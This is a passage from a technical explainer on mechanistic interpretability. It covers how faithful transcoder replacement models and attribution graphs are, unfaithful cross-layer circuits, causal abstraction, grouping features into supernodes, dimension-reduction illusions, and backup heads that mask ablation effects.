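3. Add up what these features and those of earlier layers write to this layer. Add the sum to the stream in place of the MLP's output.
4. Continue to the last layer and compute the logits.

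During training, every encoder reads streams from the original model, but in the replacement model it reads streams that contain errors from earlier layers. These errors can compound, so a good fit in each layer doesn't guarantee a good final prediction.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The replacement model that used it had the same most likely next token as the original model in 50 percent of test cases. To exclude trivial cases, the researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features, the error was 21.7 percent, with 235 features active per token.

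Such figures depend heavily on the test tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a replacement model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts for the behaviour it studies. *DifFRACT* replaces all 32 MLPs of an image model. Because there is no single next token to compare, it compares the finished images on 512 prompts.

### Matching one prompt exactly

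To explain a single prediction, an analyst can eliminate the remaining difference from the original model by using a local replacement model, the frozen and error-corrected model used to build attribution graphs. The steps for a prompt p are as follows.

1. Run the original model on p and record its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the transcoder's features from the recorded residual streams.
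3. At every layer and token position, record the error term e(p) = y(p) − ŷ(p), which is whatever the features miss.
4. Run the model again with the patterns and denominators frozen, using ŷ + e(p) as each MLP's output.

On the prompt p, ŷ + e(p) equals y(p), so every layer receives the same input as in the original model, and the logits are identical.

The match is therefore not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Their outputs would match just as well if every transcoder always output zero, because each error term would then equal the whole MLP output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error terms contain whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

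Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an explanation rests on error terms, which appear in an attribution graph as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by each node's importance, that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. If every node gets 10 percent of its input from errors, completeness is 90 percent, but after five steps only 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the influence traces back to the tokens.

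| Graph for one prompt, 18-layer model | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer transcoder scores much higher on replacement, even though the two transcoders are nearly equal on completeness. Shorter paths may explain most of this difference. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length from the Copenhagen prompt gives a predicted replacement score of about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the other. This is only a rough check, since the path lengths come from a different prompt. If shorter paths do explain most of the difference, the higher score is an improvement only where the original model also takes the shorter path.

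Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so analysts prune it. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. In one graph for an acronym, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, and pruning to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

On unusual text, the error terms can hide nearly all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

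Bringing the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's does not necessarily improve the replacement score. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and collaborators report an attempt to do this by fine-tuning GPT-2's transcoders. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Perturbing both models

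The local replacement model agrees with the original by construction, so an analyst has to perturb both to compare their mechanisms. Many obvious interventions are weak tests. If attention is frozen and the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost automatically reduce B, because the edge is computed from the same fixed weights that transmit the intervention's effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore look for knock-on effects, such as a change in a third feature, C, which B is supposed to affect.

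Their interventions on an addition problem are an example of such evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which features handle the last digit, but it couldn't predict the exact answer.

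To test the graphs more systematically, the researchers ablated every feature on 20 prompts and compared the change in each later feature with the influence the graph assigned to the pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly high but reflects only the order of the effects, not their sizes. The ablations also held the MLP outputs fixed over a short range of layers, which limits how far errors can spread.

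The strictest test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and to the original, with attention patterns frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, relative to the square of their length.

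The discrepancies compounded over more layers. The direction of the response got gradually worse, while its size could become badly wrong, more so for larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the frozen normalisation no longer scales down a stream that has grown too large. Per-layer transcoders had similar errors in direction. Their squared error was lower after one layer but accumulated slightly faster.

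These results seem to conflict with the many case studies in which interventions confirmed the graph. But in those studies, researchers usually changed several features at once, checked only whether the output moved in the expected direction, and chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect. The evidence therefore supports detailed claims about long chains of single features less well than rough claims about which groups of features matter.

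### A memorised data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example in which a transcoder fits its data well and still has a feature that the original lacks. The original model takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which needs two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Trained on random inputs, a transcoder finds exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5 percent of the training data a single repeated point, p, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that recognises p and outputs p:

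p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because the faithful solution needs three active features on the point p, while memorising it takes only one. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depends on the product of how often the point occurs and how heavily training penalises feature activity.

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the dot product is 3, so the feature correctly outputs 1 in each of the three entries. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first entry of the output should change.

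| | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Memorising feature alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The feature groups three inputs that the original model treats separately. An analyst who read the feature as part of that model's mechanism would conclude that the model had memorised p.

Olah's proposed fix is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that lists how much each output changes per unit of change in each input, near a given point. For the first three entries at p, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's consists entirely of ones. Olah added the squared difference to the training loss:

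‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, six entries differ by one, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians in a real model would take an enormous amount of compute, but multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. With this term, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted.

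The fix has limits even in principle. A transcoder could learn features with large weights and very negative biases. These would change the Jacobian a lot but be barely active, so the sparsity penalty on them would be small. An exact match might also be undesirable. If the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains one large component for that feature and perhaps nine small ones for everything else the neurons do. A transcoder that copied all ten components would reproduce the small ones it is meant to remove. Olah describes the whole note as very preliminary.

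### Two steps collapsed into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates another way cross-layer transcoders can go wrong, using a hand-built network with two MLP layers and no attention. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false.

- The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and likewise for c and d with g and h.
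- The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second-layer feature read e, f, g and h, as the network's own neuron does. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. An analyst reading the cross-layer transcoder's graph would see the inputs cause i in one step and miss that i depends on e, f, g and h.

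The loss favours this shortcut because once a feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds little to the sparsity penalty. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, when concatenated, and the tanh reduces the effect of that increase on the penalty. Activating a separate feature in the second layer can add up to λ.

One reader objected that the example would be more convincing if the researchers showed an input on which the cross-layer version gives the wrong answer, such as one with values other than 1 and −1. The reader thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers found the idea interesting but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for all numbers and still work differently.

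Both are partly right, as a hand-written shortcut shows. The feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15. Four such features, one for each input that should give "true", compute i correctly in one step. They also match the two-step network on every input between −1 and 1, so testing intermediate values would not reveal the difference. But with a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original gives i = 1 and the shortcut gives 0. An intervention reveals the difference even on ordinary inputs. Deleting e, f, g and h before the second layer sets i to 0 in the original but does not change the shortcut's answer.

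Another reader asked whether the missing step matters, since one layer is enough to compute the function. The researchers answered that a one-layer substitute can reconstruct the output perfectly, but that a transcoder is meant to help people understand how the original solved the task.

### The evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If cross-layer transcoders tend to collapse steps, more of the computation should happen in their early layers. The same researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and roughly 12 to 15 active per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout.

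They also built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the top prediction. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers.

The theory predicts this pattern, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder would also produce it to some extent. Merging a chain of seven Copenhagen features into layer 1 moves their contribution there by design. The pattern also doesn't appear everywhere. In one implementation that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe, the number of active features generally increased with depth and dropped only in the last few layers.

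A case study of Gemma-2-2B gives more specific evidence. The model has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph shows two groups of features contributing to this output, one for forms of the word "sell" and one for present-tense verbs in lists. The features for present-tense verbs were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts that listed such verbs and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

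They found no counterpart to these verb features in the cross-layer graph, which connects the output mostly to features in the first two layers. An analyst using the cross-layer graph would conclude that the model looks up a memorised text, whereas the per-layer graph suggests that the model applies general grammar and corrects the result from memory. The two accounts would lead the analyst to expect different continuations of an unfamiliar licence.

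A reader suggested that the cross-layer transcoder had missed a middle-layer feature in this one case. The researchers replied that this was their claim, but that the loss also encourages such misses, and that they were working on more cases. They also conceded that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The steering results are evidence against that, because they show that the verb features affect text well beyond the memorised licence.

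The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder separately, so that writing to two layers incurs twice the penalty of writing to one. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

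### Transcoders in larger models

Larger transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs better, but they may match the mechanism less well. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original layers in Anthropic's 18-layer model, and the match appeared to worsen as the transcoders grew. The mismatch is partly structural, because each active feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions of its input.

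Their alternative replaces each feature with a small matrix that switches on only for certain inputs:

output = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Here φ is an activation function, e_t and b_t determine when transform t is active, and U_t V_t determines what it does to the stream. In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these substitutes had lower error at the same sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, the substitutes' Jacobians also matched the original's substantially better. But a matrix is harder to interpret than a single direction, and the researchers could not always say what a transform was for.

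In the most extensive test of mechanistic faithfulness so far, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that many features are near-copies of single neurons, with closely aligned encoders and decoders. In late layers, these neuron features typically make up about half of all feature activations. In the Gemma 3 family, their share rose from 58 percent in the smallest model to 83 percent in the largest.

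In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached 0.3, which is unsurprising because they copy neurons from the original layer. All the other features together reached about 0.05 and added almost nothing to the match, which is more troubling because they are the reason for training a transcoder. Even a good transcoder should fall short of a perfect score, though, as Olah's argument about shared neurons implies.

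The other features are also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in both. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 you get by counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. An analyst whose explanation relies on a feature that isn't a copied neuron should therefore check whether the feature reappears in a second training run.

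Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons do much worse than transcoders when an analyst keeps only the most active ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this on Gemma 3 4B, but after they trained a single linear map to correct the neurons' combined output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders. The reconstruction error was still higher than with transcoders, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to make little difference to the model's predictions. These results weaken the case for transcoders over neurons, but the comparison is not purely between the two because the linear map is also trained.

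Transcoders still do better than neurons on narrow concepts. When the researchers looked for a feature that responds to a particular two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature was most active on that phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. But a feature that correctly merged the work of several layers might also resemble no single neuron. Perturbing both models would better distinguish a legitimate merger from a shortcut.

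## Merging components and reducing dimensions

Transcoders make each part of a network easier to read, but a pruned attribution graph for one short prompt can still contain hundreds of features. Analysts simplify further by sorting attention heads into a few roles, grouping features with similar meanings, or describing a vector with 64 entries by its position along three or four directions. These simplifications are accurate only if the differences they ignore don't affect what the network does next.

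### Heads with the same role

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) manually identified the circuit for prompts like the one about Mary and John. They sorted its 26 heads, out of 144 in GPT-2 small, into seven main classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises two of them: name-mover heads produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") suppress the wrong one. GPT-2 small chose the right name on 79.7 percent of the prompts in the 2026 study, and a diagram in which every class works as described can't explain its failures on the rest.

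A label can also correctly describe what a head does while merging different causes of that behavior. For example, Franco and colleagues traced the behavior of a late name-copying head to different signals for first and second names.

Sorting heads is harder in a large model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They found 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, that account for 80 percent of the total positive direct effect on the right letter. They sorted the heads by where they attend from the end of the prompt:

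- "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer.
- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed label, whatever the answer is.
- "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen what is already in the stream.

Lieberum and colleagues warn that the boundaries between these groups are not sharp. The right unit of analysis may also be larger than one head. Most of the single letter heads cannot pick the right answer alone, because they behave the same way whichever answer is right, but several of them together might.

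### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a formal account of when a simpler model correctly describes a more detailed one. They treat both as causal models, in which each variable is computed from others and an analyst can intervene by setting a variable to a chosen value. Let M be the network and M* the simplified model. A function τ translates a state of the network into a state of the simplified model, and a function ω does the same for interventions. For every intervention I that ω covers, the condition is

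τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

Here Solve gives the value of every variable after the intervention. Intervention and simplification must commute, meaning that intervening on the network and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the matching intervention. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) restates this by requiring each high-level mechanism to be compatible with the mechanisms of the low-level variables it stands for.

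Geiger and colleagues show that whenever each high-level variable stands for its own separate cluster of low-level variables, the simplification breaks down into three operations. Their example is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z = ½ (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

1. **Dropping a variable** removes it and connects its inputs directly to whatever it fed. Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive, y₃ can go.
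2. **Merging variables** turns several variables into one whose value is the list of all their values. Here y₁ and y₂ become a pair.
3. **Merging values** treats different values of a variable as the same. The pair becomes 1 if y₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it records only whether the first number is larger.

| Model | Hidden values for inputs 5 and 3 | Formula for the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
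| Original network | 2, 0 and 8 | ½ (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) | 5 |
| After dropping y₃ | 2 and 0 | ½ (y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂) | 5 |
| After merging y₁ and y₂ | (2, 0) | The same | 5 |
| After merging values | 1 | x₁ if the value is 1, x₂ if it is 0 | 5 |

All four models give the same output for every pair of positive numbers. The first two operations also preserve this agreement under interventions on the remaining variables, but the third does not. The inputs 9 and 1 produce the pair (8, 0), which the last model represents as 1, the same value it uses for the inputs 5 and 3. If an analyst runs the network on 5 and 3 but sets the pair to (8, 0), the output becomes ½ (8 + 0 + 5 + 3) = 8, while the last model still gives 5.

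Geiger and colleagues present the last model as an abstraction of the network, but this holds only if the analyst intervenes on the inputs alone. The last model chooses one of the two numbers, whereas the network adds half their difference to half their sum.

Merging values can work. In another of their examples, a hand-built network receives four shapes and reports whether the two pairs are alike, meaning both contain equal shapes or both contain unequal ones. Four hidden neurons represent whether the first pair is equal, and four others represent whether the second is. Given two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, the network outputs no. If an analyst gives the first four neurons the values they have for a square and a triangle, the output becomes yes, as the simple algorithm predicts. The researchers' code confirms that the network matches the algorithm for every such swap,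 including all 531,441 combinations of one main input with a separate source for each group of neurons.

Merging variables loses no information in this framework, because the merged variable keeps every member's value. Grouping several attention heads into one class is therefore exact. Error can enter at the next step, when the analyst replaces the heads' joint output with a short description such as "the name to copy".

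Few descriptions of a trained network will pass an exact test, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded one. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the simplified model give the same output. If every swapped value comes from the same input as the rest of the run, this is just how often the two agree on ordinary inputs. The last model in the table scores 100 percent in that case. When the values come from another input, it matches the network's output only if x₁ − x₂ is the same for both inputs.

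### Grouping features into supernodes

In attribution graphs, analysts merge features into supernodes. The graph for the acronym "DAG" has three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the analyst can treat the three features as one. The same merger might hide important differences between them on a prompt about digital cameras.

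A supernode can also hide opposite effects. If one feature raises the logit for "Austin" by 3 and another lowers it by 2, the group appears to have a weak effect of 1. Analysts therefore try to group features whose effects have the same sign.

This work can take one to two hours per graph, so researchers have begun to automate it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model a short description of each feature in graphs of Gemma-2-2B and asked it to group the features. They tested the method on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require Gemma to find an intermediate answer, in this case Texas. The method produced a supernode for the intermediate answer in 97 cases. In two others the relevant features were present but ungrouped, and in one the pruned graph had no relevant features. Switching these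 supernodes off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether another language model could use a group's description to pick out its one member from ten features. The model succeeded 67 percent of the time for groups made by people and 81 percent for automatic groups of roughly similar size. The score rose to 93 percent when the method sorted every feature in the graph, giving about 26 features per group. This doesn't show that larger groups are better, because the nine wrong options came from features left out of every group, which are easier to rule out when only irrelevant features are left out. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

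*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by their effects instead of their descriptions. For each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. To group neurons only when both profiles are similar, it combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. Negative similarities count as zero. With 64 groups, practically no pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 10 percent of pairs under a standard clustering method.

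They then set whole groups to zero on the Dallas question, which the model normally answers with "Austin" at 96.5 percent.

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital cities | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| Dallas and Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| Neurons that suppress southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

These results fit the labels, although removing most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers.

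A stricter test is to swap one concept for another. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran Gemma-2-2B on a few related prompts, used fixed rules to decide what each feature represents, and grouped the features accordingly. To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one state, its capital and a city, amplified those for Texas, Austin and Dallas, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states. Human-made groups for the Texas side worked for 38, and random features from the same layers worked for none. Choosing the most influential features without regard to meaning worked for at most 6, so the grouping matters.

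The method worked much less well on some other subjects. Swaps succeeded for 77.8 percent of pairs of book characters and 72.8 percent of pairs of states, but only 41.7 percent of pairs of products and 18.9 percent of pairs of paintings. Birardi and Paulo searched for the best combination of groups and the best amplification strength for each pair. Random features given a similar search never exceeded 7.6 percent, so the search alone doesn't explain the method's advantage, but an analyst who made one fixed intervention would probably get a lower success rate.

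All these interventions change whole groups. They are good evidence that a group matters, but weaker evidence that its members are interchangeable.

### Fewer directions, clusters and single positions

Instead of merging components, an analyst can simplify the vectors that pass between them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested three ways of doing this to a head's attention:

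- **Fewer directions:** a singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the queries and keys vary most. The analyst keeps the first few and discards the rest.
- **Cluster centres:** a clustering algorithm sorts the queries and keys into groups, and the centre of its group replaces each vector.
- **A single position:** the head puts all its attention on the position with the highest score. Unlike the other two, this method needs no sample of data.

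The researchers trained small transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Each transformer had two layers, one head per layer and a residual stream of 32 entries. They scored how well each transformer predicted closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The first layer appears to compute the nesting depth at each position. The second uses the depth to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

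Friedman and colleagues fitted the directions and clusters to 1,000 training strings and applied each simplification to the second layer. They then compared the simplified and original models on three kinds of new strings. One kind, "familiar structures", has the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training string but uses different bracket types.

| Model | Familiar structures | Unseen structures | Deeper nesting |
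|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% accurate | Nearly 100% accurate | About 75% accurate |
| Fewer directions | Close match | Diverges | Diverges |
| Cluster centres | Close match | Diverges | Diverges |
| Single position | Close match | Close match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

With only four directions, the simplified model gave the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 percent of familiar structures, but it often gave a different one on unseen structures, which the original handles almost perfectly. The familiar strings were shorter, with at most 30 tokens, but length doesn't explain the gap because it also appeared on unseen structures of up to 32 tokens. An analyst who tested only familiar structures could reasonably conclude that the head uses a four-dimensional code.

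When the simplified head attended to the wrong place, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one. This suggests that the simplification removed information about the exact depth, which is less prominent in the queries and keys than whether the depth is odd or even.

Dropping a direction that holds little of the variance can change which bracket a model attends to. Suppose one direction encodes odd or even depth as 3 or −3, and a second separates depth 4 from depth 6 as 1 or −1. The first direction holds 90 percent of the variance. For a query at depth 4, a bracket at depth 4 scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 and one at depth 6 scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, so the bracket at depth 4 correctly gets 88 percent of the attention. With only the first direction, both score 9 and get 50 percent each. Dropping the second direction looks harmless if the test strings rarely contain both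 depths.

Simplifying the head to attend to a single position causes the opposite error, overstating how well the original model generalises. On deeply nested strings, the original head often gives the right bracket the highest weight but spreads too much attention over others. For example, it might give 40 percent to the right bracket and 30 percent to each of two brackets of another type, so the wrong type gets 60 percent in total. Moving all the attention to the top position corrects this mistake, so the simplified model no longer shows the original's failure. This is the more dangerous error for anyone relying on the analysis to find failures.

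### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on models that predict the next character of computer code, with four layers and four heads per layer. They trained the models on Java functions with up to three levels of nesting, then simplified one head at a time by reducing the dimensions of its queries and keys. For characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the context also indicate which bracket comes next.

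The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which depend mostly on nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. The largest gap came from one head that seems to be an induction head. When this head was reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified and original models agreed on 75 percent of repeated names in Java and on as few as 61 percent in an unseen language. An analyst studying only the 16 dimensions would underestimate how widely this copying mechanism works.

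The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that directions and clusters fitted to the training data can't represent features that appear only elsewhere. Fitting them to a broader sample might help. The second is that a feature can matter a great deal but account for little of the variance, because it is rare in training or hard to compute. A broader sample would still leave such a feature among the discarded directions.

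A simplified model doesn't always diverge from the original on unfamiliar inputs. On a task that translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was no visible gap between the two for new combinations of words and only a small one for longer sequences. In the modular-addition network, keeping only a few directions even lowered the loss. However, researchers can check every possible input to that network, while they can only test a sample of the possible inputs for text or code.

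### Three dimensions in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues had found the same pattern in a much larger model. They took the queries and keys of Chinchilla's correct letter heads on 1,024 questions, subtracted the averages, and kept three directions. These directions captured only 65 to 80 percent of the variance, but using them to compute the heads' attention did not hurt performance on ordinary questions.

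The number three is not very surprising, because the keys form four clusters, one for each of the labels A, B, C and D, and any four points fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted. Three directions would therefore be enough to separate the labels, whatever the heads had learned about them.

The researchers changed the prompts to find out what the directions represent. They suspected that the heads detect "the Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work with any labels.

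| Change to the prompt | Result with three directions |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers, or no introduction | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels | A third to half of the loss recovered |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | No useful test, because the full model also did badly |

When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter. The heads therefore seem to use both a partly general feature for position in the list and something more specific to the original letters.

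Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program describing the heads, with a variable called "item_nums" for the keys. They concede that the name is correct only to a first approximation, since it suggests that the labels don't matter. They think such code may be good enough for a rough account of a whole circuit, but that a detailed analysis probably has to keep the linear algebra.

ACC++, the tracing method of Franco and colleagues, selects directions again for every prompt, so it doesn't permanently discard a direction just because it was unimportant in a sample. The tradeoff is that each explanation covers only one prompt.

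### Testing a merged description

A merged description implies that certain exchanges make no difference, so the analyst should test it by making those exchanges. Causal scrubbing already does this for attention heads, but the analyst should check that both the prediction and the later components stay the same.

To test a supernode, the analyst can weaken one of its features and strengthen another so that their combined direct effect on the output stays the same. If later supernodes still change, the two features have different functions. The analyst also needs to exchange values between groups, because a description that treats everything as one group would pass any test within groups but couldn't predict that giving the model the features for Texas makes it answer "Austin".

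The analyst should then repeat the same exchanges on inputs unlike those used to form the groups, directions or clusters. The test needs several kinds of unfamiliar input, since attention to a single position passed on unseen bracket structures but failed on deeper nesting. The original model must still be able to do the task on these inputs, which rules out the numbered answers in Chinchilla. The analyst should score the simplified model against the original's predictions, because single-position attention would have looked like an improvement if scored against the right answers.

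## Backup components that hide the effect of a removal

When analysts remove a component, other components can make up for the loss. Analysts often ignore a component if removing it hardly changes the output, but a small change doesn't show that the intact network wasn't using the component.

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and head B adds 1.8 only when A is silent.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Total | Cost of removal |
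|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | – |
| A | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Removing both heads would lower the logit by 2.0, ten times the sum of the reductions from removing each alone. An analyst who removes one head at a time would miss this and conclude that A barely matters and B doesn't matter at all. A's direct effect, the amount it adds directly to the logit, is also 2.0. Self-repair is the gap of 1.8 between this and the reduction from removing A alone.

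### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in GPT-2 small while checking their circuit for prompts like the one about Mary and John. Three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output, but mean-ablating all three lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 5 percent. Eight other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, had taken over. Before the removal, only four closely resembled name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the wrong name.

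*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a similar experiment. Removing the three heads lowered the logit difference by 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the total damage from removing each group separately.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

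The later layers compensated in two ways. In some cases, a later attention layer added more to the answer's logit. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. For removals in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23, the compensation was almost proportional to the removed effect, and a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variance.

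If an attention layer adds 1.0 and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, the attention layer's net effect in the intact network is 0.3. Removing the layer lowers the total by 0.3, which measures that effect correctly. A backup like head B, by contrast, adds nothing in the intact network, so the small drop after removing A understates A's contribution.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, because training with it makes a network robust to missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

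### Self-repair on ordinary text

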